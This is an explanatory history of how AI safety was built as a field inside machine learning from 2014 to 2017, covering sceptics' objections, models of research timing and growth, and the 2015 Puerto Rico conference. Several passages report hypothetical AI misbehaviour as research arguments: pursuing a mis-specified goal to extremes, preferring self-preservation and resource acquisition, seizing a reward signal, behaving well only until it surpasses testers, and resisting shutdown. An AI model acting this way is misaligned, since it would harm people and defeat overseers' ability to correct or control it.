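# Building the field of AI safety inside machine learning, 2014–2017

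## AI safety research in 2014 and the objection that it was too early

AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. In 2014 the people who worked on it were mostly thinking about future systems that could do most of the intellectual work humans do, and perhaps much more. Few of them were experts in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data or from trial and error, although it already dominated AI research. Between 2014 and 2017 a handful of institutes and funders tried to bring machine-learning researchers into AI safety. This is called field-building, which means enlarging or improving a research area through people, money, venues and shared problems, rather than doing the research itself.

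Many machine-learning researchers thought AI safety research was premature. The case for building the field is easiest to understand as an answer to that objection.

### What the worry was

The central concern was accident risk, meaning harm from a system that behaves in ways its designers did not intend, as opposed to deliberate misuse. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview for donors by the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the argument with an example from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Designers give an AI a factory to run, with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If the system is capable enough, it converts the Earth, and then more and more of the universe, into paperclips. GiveWell stressed that the system in this example understands its designers perfectly well. It causes harm because it pursues the exact goal they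 gave it, and that goal was slightly wrong.

GiveWell quoted a more mathematical version of the argument from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. In the paperclip factory example, the objective counts paperclips but does not include air quality or the town's electricity supply. If polluting the air a little more produces even one more paperclip, the optimiser will do so, and it will continue until no clean air is left. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system, even without malice or consciousness, will prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

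### Who worked on it, and why machine learning mostly did not

Two small organisations did most of this work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, its founders (Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins) originally meant to build a "Friendly" self-improving AI, and the aim later shifted to reducing the risk from unfriendly ones. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, began in 2005 and studied large threats to humanity in general. Each had a budget of roughly a million dollars a year. Cambridge had a newer Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or something comparably final.

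The Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined them in 2014. It was a volunteer-run research and outreach group in Boston, led by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It too was interested in existential risks, and at the time it focused mainly on human-level AI.

Much of the early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and then do it. They tend to favour very large problems that few others are working on, and AI safety in 2014 fit that description. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, shared this approach. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It grew out of GiveWell, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky at first doubted the prospects for AI safety work and later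 changed his mind.

GiveWell reported in August 2015 that AI safety got very little attention from dedicated researchers, and that very little of that attention came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. Several things separated safety researchers from the people who built AI systems. MIRI's papers relied on formal logic, mathematics and philosophy, which were not the everyday tools of people training neural networks. The early safety organisations also had close ties to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and to much talk of a coming "singularity". AI researchers also had professional reasons to dislike dramatic predictions. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had complained in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, meaning that disappointed expectations had led to cuts in research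 budgets.

Status also mattered. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, Peter (2016), a blogger who followed the field, recalled Yudkowsky complaining in mid-2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risk from AI. Peter found the complaint "somewhat plausible", though it was a little unfair to FHI. He thought academics considered Yudkowsky's and MIRI's arguments not prestigious enough to cite. Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who advised GiveWell on the subject, described Bostrom and Yudkowsky to Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, as coming from outside machine learning. He found their work thought-provoking, but thought it important for researchers to stick, for now, to the kind of system that people were actually building.

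### "Superintelligence" and the warnings of 2014

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Brundage (2015) noted in a journal review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, that the literature on long-term AI risk had until then consisted mostly of conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalists' books.

The book's argument rests mainly on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will have reason to seek many of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, more resources and better technology. If both are true, a powerful system with a carelessly chosen goal looks dangerous by default.

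How dangerous depends partly on speed. Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence as

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. At some point the system itself might supply most of the effort. If recalcitrance has not risen to match, improvement then feeds on itself, and a machine near human level could become vastly superhuman in a short time. Bostrom thought a fast or moderately fast transition more likely than a slow one. This bears directly on when to start work: if the transition is slow, engineers can find the problems by trial and error as they appear, and if it is fast they can't.

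Brundage thought Bostrom had shown that the possibility was worth researching, but had by no means settled the matter. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that innovation happens in too many places at once for a single project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He also cited the researcher Katja Grace, who had found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology reliably makes it progress faster. Brundage judged that none of the solutions Bostrom considered was detailed enough to implement soon, which was closer to the sceptics' view than the rest of his very favourable review.

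In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, made a similar argument in The Independent. Their opinion piece, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, took the release of the film Transcendence as its starting point. The four wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, we would not just tell them to call when they got here. Yet they saw little serious research on AI risk outside four non-profit institutes: MIRI, FHI, FLI and the Cambridge centre. Three of them had ties to these institutes. Tegmark ran FLI, and he, Hawking and Russell sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned when it publicised the article.

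In August 2014 Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and later that year he compared it to a demon. Hawking suggested late that year that advanced AI could end the human race. In January 2015 Bill Gates said more mildly that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", as quoted in TechRadar's *Scared of robots*. He expected the problem to come a few decades after machines had begun doing many human jobs.

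The book and the celebrities probably had different effects on researchers. Peter credits *Superintelligence* with a large change in how many people would admit to worrying, because it looked academic and neutral enough to cite. The celebrity warnings prompted a series of articles saying that people who build AI knew better. A typical one, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), collected replies from machine-learning researchers whom the journalist had picked for their expertise rather than their known opinions. The co-founder of one start-up, Vicarious, said his company was doing nothing about superintelligence. The journalist found that all the answers shared the theme of time, as the researchers did not expect superintelligence to take them by surprise. A companion piece, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial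 Intelligence*, put the AI researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence "in the extreme minority". Nobody had counted, so this was a reporter's impression, but it fits what GiveWell found.

### The objection at its strongest

The best version of the objection is that advanced AI might one day be dangerous, but it is too early to do much useful work on making it safe. On this view, human-level AI is decades away or more, nobody knows what it will look like, and current methods may have little to do with it. Safety measures depend on the details of the system they are meant to make safe, so most of what people invent now will not apply to the eventual systems. When those systems are closer, there will be far more researchers, with better theory and something to run experiments on, and they will do in a month what takes years today.

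In 2015, Scott Alexander described a version of the objection on his blog Slate Star Codex, though he disagreed with it. In this version, if Alan Turing had decided in 1945 to solve computer hacking, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box so that German spies could not read them. Hacking did turn out to be a serious problem, and Turing was about as able as anyone alive, but he would still have been wasting his time.

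The value of an early technical result is the chance that it applies to the systems people eventually build, times the chance that nobody else would have found it in time, times the harm it prevents. That harm may be enormous, but the objection is that the first two factors are both small, and that they shrink the further off advanced AI is. The second factor concerns what researchers call the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action.

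GiveWell took this objection seriously. It said that funding the area carried "a substantial risk" that others would do the most important work later, when the dangers were closer and easier to understand, making early efforts redundant or comparatively inefficient.

### Three different claims

The best-known sceptic was Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub (2015) shared on 27 February 2015, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that people might colonise Mars in some hundreds of years and be dying from overcrowding and pollution there, but that working on the problem now would not be productive. He repeated the comparison at a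 conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

Ng was making more than one claim. To say that the work is *too early* is to say that the danger may be real but someone should deal with it later. Ng supported this with the example of machine translation. Systems had by then been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any human could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so he concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He also claimed that *nobody can make progress* on the problem at present, saying that evil AI was so far away that he did not know "how to productively work on that". He came close to a third claim, that there is *no real risk*, when he said he saw no path by which the software he and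 his colleagues wrote would turn evil.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made only the last of these. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (May 2015) quoted his argument that the alarm confuses intelligence with autonomy, since it assumes that a smart computer will form its own goals and will. If he was right, the date of human-level AI hardly matters. But his objection misses Bostrom and Russell's argument, in which the machine needs only the goals its designers gave it. GiveWell conceded a better, related point, that losing control of an AI would require it to act as an agent, choosing actions by their expected consequences, and that people might well build useful non-agents first.

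LeCun's position differed from Ng's, though newspapers often quoted them together. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he said intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". Three years later, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported that he still thought human-level AI was decades off. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks*, drew a sensible distinction: Ng thought human-level AI was absurdly distant and forecasts beyond five years were useless, whereas LeCun and his fellow deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio thought it was far from imminent but approved of people thinking about long-term safety.

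The three claims need different evidence. Showing that a superhuman optimiser could be dangerous does not show that anyone should start work in 2014. A useful result in 2014 would refute the claim that progress was impossible then, but it would not show whether the same effort would have achieved more in 2030.

### How much of the objection survived

Ng's estimate that human-level AI was "hundreds of years" away was well outside what surveyed researchers said. Vincent Müller and Bostrom had polled AI researchers, whose median date for human-level AI was 2040. Many respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive within ten years. GiveWell had not vetted these judgments and concluded from them only that very powerful systems could exist relatively soon. The poll may also have over-represented people who already took human-level AI seriously, so it is better evidence that Ng was overconfident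 than that 2040 was right.

In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander disputed the claim that nobody could know anything about future AI designs. He argued that some problems affect very broad classes of system. Anything that learns from a reward signal has an incentive to seize control of that signal, as people and rats do when they press a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate electrodes in their brains' reward centres. He thought it would be surprising if no future AI learned from reward. He also doubted that waiting would bring better information, since a design might behave well at every level people could test and fail only once it surpassed them.

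These are decent reasons to think that early work could find the right questions, but weaker reasons to expect usable answers. Alexander hardly claimed otherwise. He was more than 95 per cent confident that human-level AI would eventually come, that far more capable AI would follow, and that our existence would then depend on its goals. He was around 50 per cent confident that useful research was already possible and that people should therefore begin right away.

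One of the more committed defenders of early work thought the sceptics were about as likely as not to be right on the practical question. GiveWell acknowledged that advanced AI might be decades away, but observed that building and shaping the field could still have consequences decades later. This suggests judging the effort by what researchers and their funders could still hope to achieve if most of the technical results of 2014 to 2017 were going to be irrelevant or redundant.

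## Why building a field early could matter more than early results

Suppose the sceptics were right that little of the technical work of 2014 to 2017 would ever apply to advanced AI. There was still a case for starting early, and it goes roughly like this:

1. AI developers and governments may need people who understand AI safety at short notice.
2. Such people take years to train.
3. Researchers recruit researchers, so a field that is bigger early on tends to be bigger later.
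4. The problems and habits that a field starts with shape the work that follows.
5. Research on specific solutions loses much of its value if people do it decades before they know what kind of system it is for.

So an hour spent early on enlarging and steering the field can be worth more than an hour spent early on solutions.

The premise about specific solutions is more or less the sceptics' own objection, so anyone who makes this argument concedes a good deal to them. The conclusion is also only that field-building could matter more than early research, which may still be well worth doing.

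### Ord on the timing of work

Much of the argument comes from *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord asked when an hour of work on a distant risk does the most good. The main reason he gave for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer, and then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Her choice would have been reasonable given what she knew, but she could have made a better-informed one by waiting.

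Ord then gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- *Course setting.* If a large effort is heading in the wrong direction, turning it sooner saves more.
- *Self-improvement.* It makes sense to get a degree at the start of a career, because there is more time left to use it. The same goes for making an organisation more efficient.
- *Growth.* An hour spent persuading others to join might produce a hundred hours of work later, as some of the people who join will recruit others.
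- *Serial depth.* Some work has to happen in stages, as the storeys of a skyscraper do, and extra people can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this one. It is also the only one of the four that favours early technical research.

He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much as it would be later. He offered these figures as illustrations, not measurements. He estimated from the Müller and Bostrom poll that most of the risk from AI was roughly 25 to 35 years away.

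A simple inequality makes the comparison easier to follow. Let *d* be the value of an hour of direct research now, relative to an hour close to the time when people need it. Let *g* be the number of extra hours of later research that an hour of field-building brings about, and *s* the chance that advanced AI holds off long enough for those hours to happen. Field-building wins when

*g* × *s* > *d*

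If *d* is a tenth, as Ord suggested, and *s* is, say, 0.8, an hour of field-building has to produce only about eight minutes of later research to come out ahead. But *g* counts only hours that nobody would have worked otherwise, so it could be zero, or even negative if clumsy promotion puts people off.

Ord made some exceptions for technical research that might be needed early, either to find out whether the risk was credible or to give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. He valued this research for its effect on the field's growth and direction, so a technical paper can itself help build the field.

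### Cotton-Barratt on the unknown deadline

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, accepted most of this but added that nobody knew when the deadline was. His paper *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) compared two cases. In the "soon" case, roughly human-level AI arrives within twenty years. Encouraging people to consider careers in AI safety may then take too long to help, and only the few people already working on the problem can do anything about it, which favours direct research. In the "later" case, AI arrives in twenty to seventy years, which leaves time for many more people to join.

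His models assume diminishing returns. When nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it should rise with the logarithm of the total work, so going from 10 to 100 researcher-years helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In a separate post, Cotton-Barratt wrote this as benefits proportional to log(*R*) plus a constant, where *R* is the resources invested. The value of an extra year of work is then proportional to 1/*R*, so a year does ten times as much good on a problem that will get a tenth of the resources.

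In his first model, work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. The value of a little extra work on the soon problem (S), divided by its value on the later problem (L), is

[*p*(S) ÷ *p*(L)] × [*n*(S) ÷ *n*(L)] × [*r*(L) ÷ *r*(S)]

where *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total work the problem will get before the deadline. He asked colleagues at FHI for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. So direct work for the soon case came out about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues mostly thought that case much less likely.

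The second model assumes that work attracts more work. The total on each problem grows exponentially, and anyone who adds 1 per cent to it today leaves it 1 per cent higher at the deadline, whenever that is. What matters now is how much work each problem has had so far, *h*:

[*p*(S) ÷ *p*(L)] × [*h*(L) ÷ *h*(S)]

The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable. Assuming that researchers recruit other researchers was enough to reverse the answer.

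Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and he was rightly hesitant to take either at face value. Five colleagues' estimates for the ratio of total work alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives about 0.12 with everyone's lowest figures and about 150 with everyone's highest. He still concluded that work aimed at the later case is useful mainly because of the attention and further work it attracts, and that people should choose it with that in mind.

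The probabilities have also changed. A ratio of 0.22 implies about an 18 per cent chance that human-level AI comes by 2035, if it comes within the seventy years at all. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) gave about a one in five chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive within five years, with a median date of 2038. With the other medians unchanged, even the growth model favours the soon case once *p*(S) ÷ *p*(L) passes one third. Direct research in 2015 was therefore probably a better choice than these researchers thought. Ord still counted founding a research field among the projects that can be very valuable if there are enough years left, but he discounted such projects for the chance that AI arrives first, so one that needs five years keeps about 80 per cent of its value.

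### Recruitment, legitimacy and norms

Early field-building could pay off through recruitment, legitimacy or norms. These can come apart, and each would leave different evidence behind.

*Recruitment* brings in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. If researchers can name the workshop, grant or paper that drew them in, that is some evidence of recruitment, but many of them might have come anyway. Comparing applicants whom a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would give much better evidence. Growth compounds only if the recruits go on to recruit others.

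A topic has *legitimacy* when established researchers accept that it is respectable to work on, publish on and fund. Legitimacy can grow in a year when nobody joins the field, because it depends on how people regard a subject they may already know about. The evidence would be conferences accepting papers on the topic, and researchers with no personal ties to the founders citing the work and supervising theses on it.

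*Norms* are shared ideas about which problems matter, what counts as a good result and what precautions a careful researcher takes. Showing that early work set them would require finding later researchers who used its definitions and methods when they had real alternatives. This kind of influence is the hardest to establish, because several people might have independently thought of the same good way to state a problem.

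*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) distinguishes awareness, meaning how much people know about a movement, from inclination, meaning how favourably they see it. This is close to the distinction between recruitment and legitimacy. Suppose a movement of 10,000 people is on course to reach a million, and a publicity stunt brings in 300 people a month early but puts off 1 per cent of all potential members because it is controversial. The stunt looks worthwhile at the movement's current size, where 1 per cent is only 100 people, but at full size the movement would lose 10,000. Cotton-Barratt concluded that small movements that might become large should usually worry more about being liked than about being known, especially when people take their opinions from those around them. The advice fits AI safety in 2014 well, because many researchers had already heard of the subject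 and thought it slightly embarrassing.

### How quickly experts arrive

There is some evidence on how researchers enter fields. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, borrowed a model from epidemiology. People start out susceptible to a new topic, become exposed to it through someone already working on it, spend a while learning, and then publish and pass it on. The number of people who begin learning each year is

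β × *S* × *I* ÷ *N*

where *S* is the number who might take the topic up, *I* the number already publishing on it, *N* the whole population and β the rate of effective contact. More active researchers means more newcomers, which is the recruitment premise in mathematical form.

The model fitted the growth of six fields, from cosmology to bird flu, very well. The learning period ranged from 1.4 to 5 years, about the length of a doctorate or a postdoctoral job, and each active researcher "infected" between 2 and 65 others. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has several adjustable parameters and lets new potential recruits enter from outside. In the best fit for three of the fields, they entered at a constant rate regardless of the community's size. Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledged that they would need better data to tell whether a field grows mainly by bringing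 in new potential recruits or by converting existing ones.

Their bird flu case also suggests that people can be ready to meet a sudden need. Research on the H5N1 strain started in earnest after the first human cases in 1997, and outbreaks drove its later growth. It had the shortest learning period of the six, and the fitted model starts with a pool of about 9,000 potential entrants. When a nearby field has many people with the right skills, an emergency can redirect them fairly quickly. Machine learning was such a field for AI safety. Persuading machine-learning researchers to take the subject seriously, and giving them work to do on it, may therefore have mattered more than training specialists from scratch.

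Without an emergency, a topic can be slow to spread between disciplines. *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (2009) followed research on kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, and estimated that disciplines took between 4 and 15.5 years to pick it up from one another. The study was a proof of concept covering only one topic, but if AI safety took even half the upper estimate to spread into machine learning, waiting for a clear warning would have been risky.

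It is easier to delay spending money than to delay training people. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who builds up stocks of research and influence over time. The model allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before advanced AI arrives, and assumes that the funder will then want to spend everything left. A funder can do that in a year, whereas a student who starts a doctorate when the alarm sounds will probably finish too late. Cook and Corlouer thought waiting was a mistake even for money. They tentatively advised spending at least 5 per cent of capital a year, when actual spending was at most 3 per cent.

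### A worked example

A hypothetical field has 10 researchers and grows by 25 per cent a year, entirely because its members recruit newcomers. After ten years it has 10 × 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 93 researchers. If someone recruits two more people at the start, it has 12 × 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 112, which is about 19 more and puts the field about ten months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The result depends heavily on where the newcomers come from. The table changes only their source and keeps the same starting point. The last column totals the extra years of work the field gets over the decade.

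| Source of newcomers | Size after ten years, without the two recruits | Size with them | Extra person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members recruit everyone | 93 | 112 | 67 |
| Members recruit at 12.5% a year, outside events bring the rest | 93 | 100 | 36 |
| Outside events bring everyone | 93 | 95 | 20 |
| Members recruit for five years, then an outside event fills the field to 500 | 500 | 500 | 16 |

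If outside events bring in everyone else, the two recruits add only two people to the field. If an outside event fills the field after five years, they make no difference to its final size, though the field gets sixteen extra years of work before then. The two might also have joined anyway. If members recruit everyone, but these two would have joined a year later without encouragement, the field ends up fewer than four people ahead.

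Cotton-Barratt had a more general formula for a movement that will eventually stop growing:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

In his example, a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring the movement's growth forward by a day, which adds 90,000 person-days of work, or about 25 years for each recruit. If the movement will stop growing at 20,000, each recruit adds only about two and a half years. He added in 2017 that he had left out the difficulty of coordinating a large group, and that for some problems the ideal community might be quite small.

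### Would the field have filled up anyway?

For AI safety, the obvious outside event is progress in AI. As systems became more capable, more people would have worried about them even if nobody had held a conference in 2015. Cotton-Barratt made the general point that if something external drives growth, such as the uptake of a new technology, enlarging a movement today could have a much smaller long-term effect. Counting researchers does not show whether outside events drove the growth, because the first three rows of the table all reach 93 people without the extra recruits.

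He replied that early work could still matter if it changed where the field ended up. In the final row of the invented example, more than 450 newcomers join the field at once. They will need supervisors and problems to work on, so the thirty or so people already there, including the ten who started the field five years earlier, could greatly influence what they do. If outside events were always going to bring people into AI safety, then the case for building the field early has to rest much more on legitimacy and norms than on recruitment.

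### Early direction can be wrong

That influence is good only if the field's early members were heading in the right direction. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died young. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published more. An earlier version of the study, covering 452 such deaths, found that outsiders' output rose by 8.6 per cent on average. The outsiders' papers drew on different literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues inferred that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leaders while those leaders are alive.

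These were stars of established fields, and the founders of AI safety in 2014 had nowhere near as much authority among machine-learning researchers. Still, the finding supports the premise that leaders shape what others work on, and it suggests that their influence can keep good ideas out.

It also exposes a weak point in Ord's argument. If people in 2014 were too nearsighted to pick the right research, they may also have been too nearsighted to pick the right course. Ord's best answer is that money, influence and committed people are useful however the problem turns out, so nearsightedness matters less when building them up. That answer works for recruitment and fairly well for legitimacy, but it is weak for norms, which are meant to commit later researchers to something. The safest norms to set early were probably broad ones, such as taking accident risk seriously, and the riskiest were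 detailed views about what an advanced AI would look like.

### A field needs something to work on

Recruitment also fails if newcomers have nothing to do. In the 2008 study, quantum computing attracted interest but grew very slowly for more than twenty years, then took off in the mid-1990s after researchers had found algorithms with a clear advantage and run the first experiments. Bettencourt and colleagues had to set the supply of potential recruits to zero until 1990 to make the model fit. Promoting quantum computing harder in 1980 might have achieved very little.

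People close to the movement saw this early. In July 2014, a commenter on Ord's essay replied that a movement needs something to form around, and that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Cotton-Barratt went further the following year, arguing that a lack of credible direct work on existential risk was holding back the growth of attention to it. He thought promotion could run ahead of direct work on global poverty because well-proven ways to help already existed. For existential risk, he recommended doing research and setting a research agenda that clearly helped with the problem, and he prioritized showing credible ways to help over having the biggest short-term effect.

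This makes the choice between research and field-building less stark than it appears from Ord's numbers, and funders can also compare research projects by how much they would help build the field. A modest result that a machine-learning researcher could reproduce and extend might do more for the field than a deeper one that only its author could follow.

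## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a private conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico. FLI wanted AI researchers to meet the people who worried about AI and to agree with them on research worth doing.

### Who organised it and who came

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven, nine of whom did AI research or ran AI companies. The committee included all three founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in January 2014, along with Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. The two members from outside AI were Tegmark and Erik Brynjolfsson, who studied the economics of technology at MIT. Nobody on the committee worked for MIRI or FHI. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer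 of Skype, and two organisations he had co-founded, FLI and the Cambridge centre, supported the conference with money and organisational help.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet for the conference, contains biographies of 77 participants. Sorting them by main occupation gives roughly this:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and founders of AI companies | 24 | Russell, Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Ilya Sutskever (Google) |
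| People on the edge of AI research | 6 | Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science |
| Members of MIRI, FHI, FLI and the Cambridge centre | 20 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tegmark, the philosopher Huw Price |
| Economists and business researchers | 5 | Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson |
| Lawyers | 3 | Kent Walker, Google's general counsel |
| Ethicists and moral psychologists | 4 | Wendell Wallach (Yale) |
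| Others | 15 | Musk, other investors, Google policy staff, scientists from other fields |

A few participants could be classified differently, but between 30 and 40 per cent came from mainstream AI and about a quarter from the four institutes. The AI researchers included Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Richard Sutton, who had co-written the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, also took part. But the list does not include Ng, LeCun, Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate.

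### Privacy first

Only one of the five main sessions was about superintelligence. Saturday began with overview talks on law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future, followed by a session on jobs and the economy. On Sunday morning, researchers including Hassabis discussed whether and when anyone would build human-level AI. The organisers put off questions about such machines' goals until the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", named after the runaway self-improvement that Bostrom had described. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gave the talks, and Yudkowsky sat on a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Monday's session covered legal questions such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. On both full days, the organisers left more than two hours after lunch for informal discussion on the beach.

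FLI let in no journalists and did not publicise the conference until it was over. The usual Chatham House rule lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. FLI adopted a stricter version, promising not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission.

FLI said it kept the meeting private to encourage candid discussion. Privacy also protected the participants' reputations. In 2014, an AI professor who speculated about superintelligence in public could expect a headline about killer robots. In Puerto Rico, the same professor could admit to a worry, or tell Bostrom he was wrong, without attracting that kind of coverage. The organisers then offered a statement that even sceptics could sign, and the public learned who had attended only after that. Outsiders therefore first heard of the meeting together with the names of DeepMind's founders and the president of AAAI. This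 order was consistent with Cotton-Barratt's advice to put being liked before being known.

No public record of the discussions exists, so anyone who wants to know whether the sceptics changed their minds has to rely on what participants chose to write afterwards.

### A letter that sceptics could sign

According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey drafted an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. FLI released both on 11 January (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*).

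The letter is only a few paragraphs long and appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Much of it is about the progress of AI research and the good that could come of it, perhaps including the end of disease and poverty. The signatories then recommend more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They conclude that this research is important and timely, and that people can pursue concrete directions today.

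The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety" or "superintelligence", and its strongest word for anything bad is "pitfalls". The signatories gave no date for human-level AI and did not ask anyone to slow down or any government to regulate.

To sign the letter, a researcher had to accept that useful work could already be done, at least on AI systems in general, but could still think that superintelligence was centuries away or would never be dangerous. LeCun signed, and so did Etzioni, who thought the danger wasn't real. Anders Sandberg, an FHI researcher who attended the conference, considered this breadth a merit. He explained in *Artificial intelligence* (2015) that one of the main reasons for the letter was that so little effort had gone into controlling complex and adaptive technology, and he thought it made sense even for people unworried about superintelligence.

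### How the research priorities joined near and distant problems

The longer, more ambitious document was published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The published version lists short-term priorities and then long-term ones. The short-term half includes unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and the law on self-driving cars, as well as computer science. The long-term half is about systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Four technical problems appear in both halves and connect them.

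| Problem | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: proving that a system meets its specification | Software for a self-driving car | A system that repeatedly modifies itself |
| Validity: making sure the specification is what people want | A robot vacuum cleaner with a badly chosen goal | A very capable system that has to learn human values |
| Security: preventing manipulation by outsiders | Keeping hackers out | Containing a system that might itself do harm |
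| Control: correcting a system that is already running | Handing a car back to its driver | Systems that do not resist being switched off |

Validity shows the connection best. A proof that an AI system is safe has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can behave badly because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is not what people wanted. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The right goal is a clean floor. The robot fails for the same reason as Bostrom's paperclip factory, but an engineer can take the vacuum cleaner example seriously without holding any view about superintelligence.

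Mainstream researchers could work on the small version of a problem for ordinary reasons, which gave them a respectable way into AI safety. This approach assumed that the small and large versions would have related solutions, and even Russell and colleagues doubted this for verification. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency. A self-improving AI would therefore struggle to prove that a successor that reasoned the same way was trustworthy. A self-driving car that never rewrites itself doesn't raise this difficulty, and Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome it.

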